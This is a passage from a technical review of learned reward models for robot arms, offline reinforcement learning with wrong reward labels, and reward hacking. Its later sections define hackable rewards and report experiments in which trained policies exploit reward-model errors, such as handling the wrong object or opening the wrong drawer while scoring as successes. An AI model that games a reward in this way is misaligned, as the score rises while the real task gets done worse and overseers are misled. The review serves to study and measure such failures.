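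An experiment with the 4B model shows the same pattern. Lee and colleagues retrained it without some of the made-up failures:

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training without made-up failures raised the overall error to 1.450 but hardly changed the error on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures cover too few robots and scenes to train a general model. That is plausible, but most of the other test groups consist of successes and failures made by the same two methods, so training on made-up failures was bound to help there. The experiment doesn't show that made-up failures help a model recognise real failures on a robot when it has no real failures from that robot to learn from.

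Accuracy also varies widely between robots. GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one set of kitchen tasks with a Franka arm and 1.366 on tabletop tasks with a two-armed PR2. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one Franka dataset, at 0.395, but 1.491 on another in which the arm pushes and turns objects without grasping them. RoboReward 8B did badly on episodes of two arms handling a towel, with an error of 1.394. Most of these groups have fewer than 100 test episodes, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A laboratory with an unusual robot therefore can't rely on a model's overall error.

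### Training a real arm with RoboReward

Lee and colleagues then used the rewards to train a real WidowX arm online. The arm started with a policy that had learned by imitation, and the training algorithm changed the random noise that the policy turns into actions. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 85 episodes. A person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave one reward at the end of each episode. The success rates come from 20 trials per task:

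| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Pull a drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

This is good evidence that a general reward model can replace a person for some tasks on hardware, but how far it falls short of a person is less certain. Ten successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, and 15 successes with a rate from about 51% to 91%. Lee and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and results can differ considerably from one run to the next. The tasks and scenes were new to RoboReward, but its training data includes 3,826 examples from a dataset recorded with the same arm, the WidowX.

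Errors in Gemini's scores show why the robot learned so little from them. Gemini gave a 5 to an episode in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but a 2 to one in which the robot opened the drawer. It gave another 5 to an episode in which the monkey still hung above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe these videos in detail, it named the objects correctly, down to the label on a can of beans. But it described fingers closing around the handle and pulling in the failed drawer attempt, and its description of the successful one ended before the drawer opened. The model apparently filled in what usually happens in such a scene, which is a serious flaw when the reward depends on what happened in the video.

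The model with the lower benchmark error also led to better policies, but with only two models, the rankings by error and policy performance had an even chance of agreeing by coincidence. Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence in simulation. They compared many versions of a reward model on three tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the performance of the trained policy.

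### Comparing whole episodes

RoboReward needs a score for every training video. Cabi and colleagues' reward model learned from comparisons between frames of one episode. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, built one that also compares whole episodes, so it can learn from failed attempts that have no scores. Also based on Qwen3-VL, it has three outputs:

- **Progress:** a number from 0 to 1 for each frame.
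- **Success:** the probability, for each frame, that the task is complete.
- **Preference:** given two videos and one instruction, the probability that the first video fulfils it better.

The training loss adds up the errors of all three outputs. In use, Robometer normally takes one video and outputs progress and success, so the preference output mainly serves to improve what the network learns during training. The researchers create the video pairs for this output automatically. They might pair a success with a failure at the same task, or pair videos of two different tasks and judge both against the instruction for one. The video that doesn't match the instruction is labeled the worse of the two and given a progress label of 0 throughout, even if the robot did its own task perfectly.

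A third kind of pair comes from playing part of a successful video in reverse, a technique from an earlier model, ReWiND. Suppose eight frames show a robot lifting a block. Playing frames 1 to 6 and then 5, 4 and 3 produces a video in which the block rises and sinks again. The progress labels rise and fall with the block, and the normal video is labeled as the better of the two. This gives the network examples of lost progress without anyone recording a failure. However, the reversed motion can be physically unrealistic. A real block usually falls because the gripper opens, but the reversed video shows a closed gripper lowering it. Reversed pouring would make nuts fly back into the spoon.

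The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 episodes from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and simulated failures. There are fewer separate recordings than episodes, because the researchers counted different descriptions, and sometimes different camera views, of the same recording as separate episodes. They also turned 34,098 long recordings from one source into 216,911 episodes by adding the shorter steps within them.

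Comparisons also make noisy data usable. SOAR is a collection of episodes that robots gathered on their own. Many of them had a wrong success label from a vision-language model or a task that was impossible in the scene. Liang and colleagues used another model to filter out 45% of the episodes and used the rest only for comparisons.

### Elapsed time as a progress label

For successful episodes, Robometer gets its progress labels from the clock. Frame $t$ of an episode with $T$ frames has the label

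$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

so a frame halfway through counts as half done. The label therefore depends on the operator's pace as well as on the scene.

In the cube-pushing task, suppose one operator spends six seconds lining up the fingertip and four seconds pushing, while another lines up in two seconds and also pushes for four. When the fingertip touches the cube, the cube hasn't moved yet and is equally far from the mark in both recordings, but the label is 0.6 in the first and 0.33 in the second. If the images don't show how long the operator spent lining up, a network will learn roughly the average, 0.47.

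Recordings also tend to continue after the robot has finished, because operators take a moment to stop them or move the arm back first. In one dataset, the task is usually complete after 70% of the video. Without a correction, the first frame showing the finished task would be labeled 0.7, and the label would keep rising even though the task was already done. Liang and colleagues looked at ten videos from each dataset, chose a cutoff by which nine of the ten were complete, and counted every later frame as finished. This removes most of the error, but the same cutoff applies to every episode in a dataset, whether its operator was quick or slow. Liang and colleagues used the most irregular datasets only for comparisons.

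The progress model in *Large Reward Models* learns from eleven elapsed-time labels per video, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On unseen videos, its average error against these labels was 0.302. Always answering 0.5 would have had a lower error, 0.273, if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven values. But when compared with a simulator's record of the task, the same model's scores ordered 80% to 93% of pairs correctly, depending on the policy. The model had evidently learned something useful about progress that its error against the elapsed-time labels didn't show.

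The problem is worst for episodes with mistakes. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) presents a benchmark and a model for such episodes.

### Ranking good and bad attempts

Researchers often test a progress model by checking whether its scores rise steadily during successful videos. They usually measure the correlation between the score and the frame's position in time, which is 1 when the score rises in a straight line. Robometer reached 0.94 on videos from laboratories and scenes outside its training data, compared with 0.88 for RoboReward. Because the videos contain no failures, a model could do well on this test by estimating how much time had passed.

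Liang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. Their measure, Kendall's $\tau_a$, is

$$\tau_a = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Robometer scored 0.64 in the results table, though the article's text gives 0.66. Without ties, a score of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order. RoboReward's 4B version scored 0.50 and its 8B version 0.47. Ties add nothing to the result, which probably lowers RoboReward's because it can give only five different scores.

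To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, the researchers also trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, and it scored 0.55. The larger dataset then accounts for the rise from 0.55 to 0.64. They also removed parts of the training:

| Training | Correlation with time on successes | Ranking score | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
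| With comparisons, but no failed episodes | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed episodes | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time barely changes, while the ranking score doubles. A model trained only on elapsed time gives successes an average final score 0.08 higher than failures, and a policy could learn little from a difference that small. The correlation on successful videos alone is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model can recognise failure.

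The ranking score also depends on how the network compares videos. Liang and colleagues got 0.33 when the network scored each video separately and the scores were combined with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the dressing system, and 0.64 when it processed both videos together.

The size of the test is uncertain because the article gives 976 episodes in one place and lists 571 in another. The videos come from several institutions and include robots absent from the training data. Liang and colleagues also used Robometer's rewards to train policies on real robots, both from recorded data and online, and report higher success rates than with RoboReward.

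### What other models take in and put out

General reward models differ in what they need from the user. Some score a whole video, while others compare two frames or require a picture of the goal. The ranking scores below all come from Liang and colleagues' test:

| Model | Takes in | Gives out | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Instruction and shuffled video frames | Progress for each frame | 0.19 |
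| ReWiND | Instruction and video | Progress | 0.01 |
| VLAC | Instruction and two frames | Change in progress, from −1 to 1 | 0.08 |
| Robo-Dopamine | Instruction, several camera views and a goal image | Steps forwards or backwards, added up into progress | 0.45 |
| TOPReward | Instruction and video | Probability of answering that the task is complete | 0.13 |
| RoboReward 8B | Instruction and video | One score from 1 to 5 | 0.47 |
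| Robometer | Instruction and one or two videos | Progress, success and preference | 0.64 |

GVL and TOPReward use existing vision-language models without further training. GVL shuffles the video frames because a model given them in order can output rising progress scores regardless of what the frames show. TOPReward prompts the model with a question about whether the robot completed the task and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward, which gives a finely graded signal without requiring the model to generate a number. VLAC can also control the robot, since the same network produces actions.

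The comparison puts some of the models at a disadvantage. Robo-Dopamine ran without the goal image it normally uses. ReWiND is a much smaller network, designed to learn from a few demonstrations in one setting. Liang and colleagues retrained it on their million episodes, but that didn't help it rank attempts.

*Large Reward Models* trains a separate model for each kind of output. One compares two frames and outputs +1 if the later frame is closer to the goal or −1 if it is further away. Another rates task progress from a single frame in steps of 0.1, and a third predicts whether the task is complete. All three take the instruction as input and can also take the first frame of the episode for reference. The comparison model generates a short explanation before each answer and takes about seven seconds, while the others take less than half a second. Even half a second is long for a robot that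 acts many times a second, so the researchers requested a new reward only every ten steps and reused it in between.

*Large Reward Models* compares several reward models by training a policy further in simulation. The policy started at a success rate of 55.6% and reached 60.7% with the simulator's true reward. It reached 58.9% with the paper's own progress model and 57.4% with Robometer, but ended below its starting point with RoboReward (53.4%) and TOPReward (51.1%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of one or two points mean little. RoboReward was also at a disadvantage because its developers intended it for finished episodes. Adding the outputs of the paper's three reward models gave 55.3%, worse than using any one of them.

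On real robots, the researchers used the progress scores to select data for cloning. They recorded 60 attempts per task, copied the ones with high scores several times, cut others off shortly after their best moment and discarded the rest. They did the same with scores from Qwen3-VL without reward training. Each success rate comes from 60 trials:

| Task | Starting policy | Data chosen by Qwen3-VL | Data chosen by the trained progress model |
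|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The drawer result is the most informative. Both policies came from the same 60 attempts, but the success rate fell by more than half with the untrained model's scores and rose with the trained model's scores. The untrained model did slightly better on the tissue task, so reward training didn't help on every task. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on attempts that people had judged good, which would have shown how close either model came to human judgement.

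### Reward models since mid-2026

Recent models mostly try to fix the training labels. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists DenseReward, which learns step-by-step progress from synthetic failures, and WARP-RM, which learns progress and its speed from successful videos. Like WARP-RM, *Dream2Reward* (2026) needs only successful demonstrations, but it judges transitions between states, while most earlier models judge individual states.

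AnyviewMeter, also in the survey, adapts Robometer to different viewpoints by adding information about the camera's geometry. LLM-as-a-Verifier uses Qwen 3.6 without further training. It averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, much as TOPReward uses the probability of "true".

Most of these models still mainly output progress, and each comes with its own tests, so their published scores are hard to compare. *RoboValue* (2026) provides a common benchmark with both simulated and real episodes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests how rewording an instruction changes the reward for the same video, a weakness that ordinary accuracy scores can miss.

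## What wrong reward labels do when a policy learns only from recorded data

Offline algorithms tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the recorded data, so they usually keep the policy close to that data. This also prevents the policy from exploiting many reward errors, but not those within the recorded data.

### Overrated actions and how CQL lowers them

Even with perfect rewards, a value network can overrate actions that are missing from the recordings. Suppose the recordings contain one push from a certain cube position, and its value is 0.7. The network also estimates the values of five pushes that nobody tried. Each is really worth 0.4, but the estimates are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The errors average out to zero, yet an algorithm that picks the highest estimate will choose the push at 0.9 and overrate it by 0.5. That estimate is then used to calculate the value of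 the step before, so the error spreads backwards as it would from a wrong label.

A robot that could practise would try the push, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an offline learner has no such correction. Their algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty that lowers high estimates for unrecorded actions. One version minimises

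$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $y$ is the usual target, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so it pushes down hardest on the highest estimates. The term after it pushes recorded actions back up. In the example, the penalty pushes the 0.9 estimate down with a strength of 0.25 (times $\alpha$) and the zero estimate with 0.10, while the recorded push gets a net upward push of 0.80. The squared error keeps the recorded push near its target.

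Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. The true value here is the return under the recorded rewards, so if the dataset gives a grasp of the wrong object a reward of 1, that grasp keeps its high value however much the algorithm lowers its other estimates. Levine and colleagues also note that the method tends to underestimate values too much.

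### How IQL avoids the question

IQL, which several of the real-robot studies used, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a state value $V$ with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

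The symbol $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions, and a higher $\tau$ moves it towards the best of them. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, $V$ comes out equal to $\tau$, so a setting of 0.9 gives 0.9. The action values then learn from $r + \gamma V(s')$, which involves no guess about untried actions. Finally, the policy copies each recorded action with the weight

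$$w(s,a) = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, all the weights are 1 and the method is plain cloning. A large $\beta$ makes the policy copy almost only the actions with the highest estimated values. An action that isn't in the data has no weight to increase. This protection is incomplete because the policy is a neural network and can still produce a movement between two recorded ones, or act oddly in an unfamiliar state.

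### Ten wrong labels in a hundred episodes

A small invented dataset makes the effect of a wrong label easy to calculate. It has 100 episodes, each a single step from the same starting state, and the instruction is to pick up the green block. In 60 episodes the gripper lifts nothing, and the label is 0. In 30 it lifts the green block, and the label is 1. In the other 10 it lifts the red block, but the reward model wrongly gives these episodes a label of 1.

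Each episode has one step, so its value is its label. $V$ is the same for all 100 episodes, so it cancels out of each episode's share of the total weight. With $\beta = 2$, each episode's weight is proportional to $\exp(r/0.5)$, which is 1 for a label of 0 and 7.39 for a label of 1.

| Outcome | Share of the recordings | Share after weighting | Share with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing grasped | 60% | 17% | 21% |
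| Green block | 30% | 62% | 76% |
| Red block | 10% | 21% | 3% |

A policy that reproduces the weighted shares succeeds about twice as often as a cloned policy, but it also picks up the red block about twice as often. Anyone who counts only successes will see a large improvement. Raising $\beta$ removes only the empty grasps, until the shares reach 75% green and 25% red. The ratio of green to red stays the same because both blocks have identical labels.

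Now suppose the same reward model would also give a 1 when the gripper blocks the camera, but no recording shows this. The error does the policy no direct harm, because the policy has no example of it to copy. It is also much harder to find. A person can catch the ten red blocks by watching the 40 episodes labelled 1, but can't catch a mistake about a situation that was never recorded. The error stays in the reward model for whoever uses it next.

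### Good policies from useless rewards

A policy that stays close to the recordings must get much of its behavior from them, whatever the rewards are. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the extent of this effect only in simulation. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, including CQL and IQL. The data came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks.

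In D4RL's hopper task, a robot has to hop forward quickly without falling over. ATAC is an algorithm that plans for the worst case consistent with the data. The policies it trained on the wrong rewards were often better than cloned policies, and in some cases better than those it trained on the true reward.

This happens because an episode stops when the hopper falls, so the long recordings are mostly those in which it hopped well. A pessimistic algorithm treats anything outside the data as the worst case, so it favours behaviour that the recordings cover for a long time, which here means staying upright. For the runs with wrong rewards, the researchers also removed the last steps of the falls, which put the falls themselves outside the data.

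Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, in which it maximises the labelled reward $\tilde r$ but must not leave the recorded states and actions:

$$\max_\pi\; V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

The cost $c$ is 1 for any state and action missing from the data and 0 otherwise. The solution does well on the real task if the data meet two conditions. The recordings must cover what the best policy would do, and any policy that does well on the wrong reward without leaving the data must also do well on the true one. Li and colleagues call the second condition a positive bias. Recordings of a perfect expert satisfy it because the only way to stay within the data is to act like the expert.

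Some of the hopper data comes from many different policies, so it includes many ways to stay upright without getting far. On that data, wrong rewards generally produced worse policies than the true reward. Episodes of the half-cheetah, a running robot, all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. Wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning on this data. When the half-cheetah recordings ranged from terrible to nearly perfect, the policies got worse as the rewards became more wrong.

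Varied data helped Cabi and colleagues' robot arm, which learned from a corrected reward model, but with a bad reward it gives the policy more bad behaviour to learn.

The Meta-World results are closer to robot manipulation. Each of the 15 tasks had 110 episodes, 10 from a script that performs the task and 100 from the same script with strong random noise added. The two most cautious algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally matched or beat behavior cloning despite the wrong rewards, and clearly beat it on tasks such as pushing an object and inserting a peg. IQL's success rate fell gradually as the rewards became more wrong.

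But these datasets still contained information about success. A successful episode included a signal that the task had ended, while a failed one ran out of time after 500 steps. The algorithms treat a successful episode as if it could continue safely forever and a failed one as if it led to unknown states, so the signal works much like a hidden success label. On a real robot, a person or a detector has to supply that signal. If a detector stops the recording when the arm lifts the red block, that episode gets the same favourable ending as a real success, and the survival instinct will favour it too.

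The bias can also work against what the user wants. Li and colleagues warn that when data is biased this way, even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour.

### Zero rewards for everything unlabelled

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a practical use for wrong rewards, again in simulation. A laboratory often has a few labelled episodes of its task and many unlabelled ones from other work. Their method gives every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, zero, even if it shows a success. They combined this with CQL and tried it on opening and closing doors and drawers:

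| Treatment of the unlabelled data | Average success over four tasks |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 33% |
| Label it with a learned reward model | 41% |
| Label it zero | 56% |
| Label it with the true reward | 59% |
| Label it zero and use only steps with high estimated values | 71% |

The averages have margins of roughly 6 to 13 percentage points, so the gap between zero and true rewards means little. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The learned reward model reached 99% on closing the door, compared with 12% for zero labels, but 0% on opening it, compared with 52% for zero labels.

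Giving every unlabelled recording a reward of zero helps, even though it labels some successes as failures. Suppose a person labels a random tenth of the recordings and the rest get zero. A successful step then has an average reward of 0.1 and a failed step still has 0, so their order doesn't change, and the algorithm gets ten times as much data on how the robot and the objects move. The zeros can also only make a reward too low, whereas a learned model makes mistakes in both directions, and Yu and colleagues argue that training steers the policy toward the overestimates. They also suspect a simpler cause, that there was too little labelled data to train a good reward model.

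The hopper tests help separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of poor data. Each policy had 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. An expert scores around 100.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Unlabelled steps set to zero | True rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Mediocre | 77 | 65 | 65 |
| Mediocre | Random | 29 | 10 | 39 |
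| Random | Expert | 10 | 96 | 103 |

In the first row, the extra data hurt performance even with true rewards, so the labels were not the cause. In the second row they were, because the same data helped with true rewards and hurt with zeros. Most surprisingly, the policy in the third row learned the good behaviour even though nearly all of it had a reward of zero. Expert steps made up about 99% of the data, so staying close to the data meant acting like the expert.

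### Benchmarks that barely test the reward

These results also cast doubt on some successes with learned rewards. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced all the rewards in each of 17 simulated D4RL tasks with zero or with the dataset's average reward. Only five tasks showed the performance drop of at least 20% that they required for comparing reward-learning methods.

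Shin and colleagues trained policies with advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions much as IQL does in its final step. If all the rewards are zero, it reduces to cloning. On a mediocre hopper dataset, the policy scored 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 with the average reward at every step. In a maze, the same change lowered the score from 135 to 31. The maze recordings show a ball rolling to one random place after another, so only the reward identifies the goal.

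Only one of the five tasks has a robot arm, in a simulated kitchen, and its score rounded to 0.3 with both true rewards and zero rewards. With three training runs per task, it is doubtful that even this task depends on the reward.

When the recorded data is varied, the reward can almost entirely determine what a policy learns to do. Shin and colleagues trained one policy to run clockwise laps of an open maze and another to run anticlockwise laps, using the same recordings for both. The rewards came from people's choices between short clips, and none of the recordings contained a complete lap.

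A reward model can therefore lead to a good policy on expert data without having contributed anything. Li and colleagues suggest training with zero, random and negated rewards as a control, and turn the results into an estimate of the data's bias:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}})}$$

Here $J^*$ is the estimated best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of the three policies. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three policies gets 90, the estimate is 10. If that policy gets only 20, the estimate is 1.25. In the second case, a good result with a learned reward is much stronger evidence that the reward helped.

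### Mixed recordings on a real arm

Liang and colleagues tested rewards on a physical SO-101 arm, which does not appear in Robometer's training data. They trained policies offline with IQL on recordings that included many failures. For the first task, putting bread in an oven, they recorded 30 successes and 45 failures. The second task was to put a red bowl on a blue plate in a cluttered scene. Its dataset held 20 successes and 15 failures of that task, and the same numbers for each of two other tasks, putting a marker in a pen cup and putting a red cup on a purple coaster.

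Policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as policies trained with either RoboReward's rewards or a sparse reward given only at the end, whichever did better on each task. RoboReward did about as well as the sparse reward.

Part of the difference probably comes from the delay between a movement and its reward. Of the three discount factors tried with each reward (0.9, 0.95 and 0.99), Robometer worked best with 0.9. At that setting, a reward of 1 that arrives 50 steps later is worth only 0.005 now, so a sparse reward hardly affects which early movements the policy copies. At 0.99 it is worth 0.61, but the value estimates then depend on events much further ahead and become noisier. Robometer's score rises during the episode, so a good early movement gets credit almost immediately.

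RoboReward is meant to score finished episodes, but it had to score each moment from the video so far. Its five levels provided little detail, and it often gave high scores to poor attempts. It still matched the sparse reward, which suggests that IQL tolerated some of these errors.

The size of Robometer's 2.4-fold advantage is uncertain because each policy had only 20 trials. For example, 12 successes against 5 would give that ratio, but those counts are compatible with true success rates of 36% to 81% and 9% to 49%, respectively. The researchers also chose the best discount factor and the best saved policy for each reward. The three-way comparison doesn't show how well IQL with zero rewards, or cloning only the successful episodes, would have done.

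This result is compatible with the simulated ones, in which wrong rewards did little harm when most of the data was good or when bad attempts ended early. In the bread dataset, by contrast, 60% of the episodes are failures, and a policy can follow one of them without leaving the data. The policy needs rewards or some other signal to show which recordings to prefer, as the rewards did for CRR on the real Weak&Expert pushes.

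However, the experiment did not test deliberately wrong rewards. The sparse reward was presumably correct and still did worse than Robometer's imperfect estimates, so its problem was a lack of detail.

For the bowl task, a reward also has to identify the right objects. The dataset contains 60 successful episodes, but only 20 show the bowl going onto the plate. A reward model that detected neat placement regardless of the object would label all 60 as successes, and two thirds of the behaviour it rewarded would belong to another task.

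## How further training exploits a learned reward

A policy that keeps practising can encounter errors in the learned reward that don't appear in the recorded data, and training then reinforces whatever behaviour scored well. This is easy to miss because a robot can get better at its task while also learning to perform it on the wrong object.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by the expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$ that they give to the same policy. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

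$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Let $J_1$ be a policy's return under an imperfect reward, often called a proxy, and $J_2$ its return under the true reward. The rewards are hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises $J_1$ but lowers $J_2$, so the robot scores higher while doing its job worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and training that raises $J_1$ can never lower $J_2$.

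Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

This is a very demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions and consider all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random. They prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy can fail even if it puts all the outcomes in the right order, as in this invented version of the cube task:

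| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cube on the mark | 1 | 1 |
| Cube stops just short | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cube not moved | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always stops just short of the mark has a true return of 0.6 and a proxy return of 0.4. A policy that reaches the mark half the time and otherwise never touches the cube has a return of 0.5 under both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

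Non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist if the choice is limited to a finite list of policies. But a neural network can represent an enormous range of policies, so practically every learned reward is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because it counts a reward as hackable if any harmful change in policy exists, however unlikely training is to find it.

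A later definition compares the trained policy with the base policy that training started from. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Under the matching definition in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy. A proxy that correlates well at the start can still be hackable, because the trained policy will visit other states.

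### Why a low error is no guarantee

Low prediction error also does not guarantee low regret after training, according to a 2025 result by Fluri and others that Luo and colleagues cite in the CriticHack preprint of October 2026. Regret is the gap between a policy's true return and the best achievable one.

The reward model's average error after further training can be bounded if the policy has not changed too much. Let $e$ be the model's average absolute error on episodes from the starting policy. If training makes no episode more than $c$ times as likely as it was, the average error on the new policy's episodes is at most $c \times e$. With an error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.1 when $c = 5$. When $c = 50$, the bound is 1, which is the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing. If the new policy does something that the starting policy would never do, no finite $c$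 exists.

The worst case requires all the error to be in a few rare episodes that training then makes common. This can arise in practice because policy training favors exactly those episodes.

### Full marks for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues observed such false successes on hardware. They trained a Franka arm online to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The starting policy, a general-purpose model called π0, succeeded in 20% of trials. They left π0 unchanged and trained a second network for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, to choose the noise that π0 turns into actions.

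At each step, the robot's reward was the reward model's score, between 0 and 1, minus 1. The model's output also determined when the task counted as complete. The episode ended when Robometer's success probability exceeded 0.6 or, in the comparison run, when RoboReward output a 5. Otherwise it ended after 240 steps.

A false success therefore gives the robot a high score and also stops it losing points. Suppose the model's score averages 0.5 throughout. Putting the bowl on the table after 150 steps gives a total of about −75, while picking up something else after 60 steps and getting a 5 for it gives about −30.

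| | Starting policy | Trained with RoboReward | Trained with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn into the pot, then the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| True successes detected in training | – | 6 | 18 |
| False successes detected in training | – | 45 | 0 |

The counts in the last two rows come from the article's appendix. RoboReward classified 51 episodes as successes, but 45 of them were failures. In many of those 45, the arm had handled an object other than the bowl. The policy still seems to have improved, so the scores must have contained some useful information.

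In the two-stage task, the robot moved on to the second stage when the system detected success in the first. RoboReward often gave a 5 when the corn had landed near the pot, and the system then instructed the robot to put the lid on. After training, the robot often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack.

Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, ran this comparison and chose both success thresholds. They used the 4B version of RoboReward to decide when an episode was finished, although its developers intended it for episodes that had already finished. With 20 test trials per policy, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 55% and 85% about one time in twelve. Chance in the trials is a much less likely explanation for the two-stage gap, but Liang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The false-positive counts are stronger evidence because they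 show the error that the policy was learning from.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer reported no false successes in that scene, but it did much worse when the wrong object closely resembled the right one. In the CriticHack experiments, Luo and colleagues told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. An episode counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further.

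They started with a diffusion policy, which begins with random noise and refines it into a movement in several steps. It had learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward, and in 512 test episodes it succeeded in 17.2% and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They trained it further with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5,040 episodes per run. At the end of each episode, the policy received a reward equal to Robometer's success probability for the last image. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy on the true completion signal, which the simulator calculates from how far the middle drawer is open.

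| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Robometer's progress and success, as in the bowl experiment | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. After three more runs with each reward, the rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3 ± 3.3 points higher for policies trained on Robometer than for those trained on the completion reward. The task, starting policy and algorithm were the same, so the difference comes from the reward.

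The success rate also overstates how much the Robometer policies improved. Over all eight runs, it rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase came from episodes where the robot opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one further out. Completion training added 14.5 points, of which only 3.7 came from such episodes.

These results include an example of a hackable pair. The eight Robometer policies scored an average of 0.056 higher on Robometer than the eight completion policies, but their average success rate was 4.5 points lower, so choosing between the two sets by Robometer score would select the worse one.

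Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy on a different drawer layout and compared its episodes before and after Robometer training, using the same random seeds. Across five runs, 302 episodes that had first failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly replaced attempts that achieved nothing, many of them with attempts on the wrong drawer.

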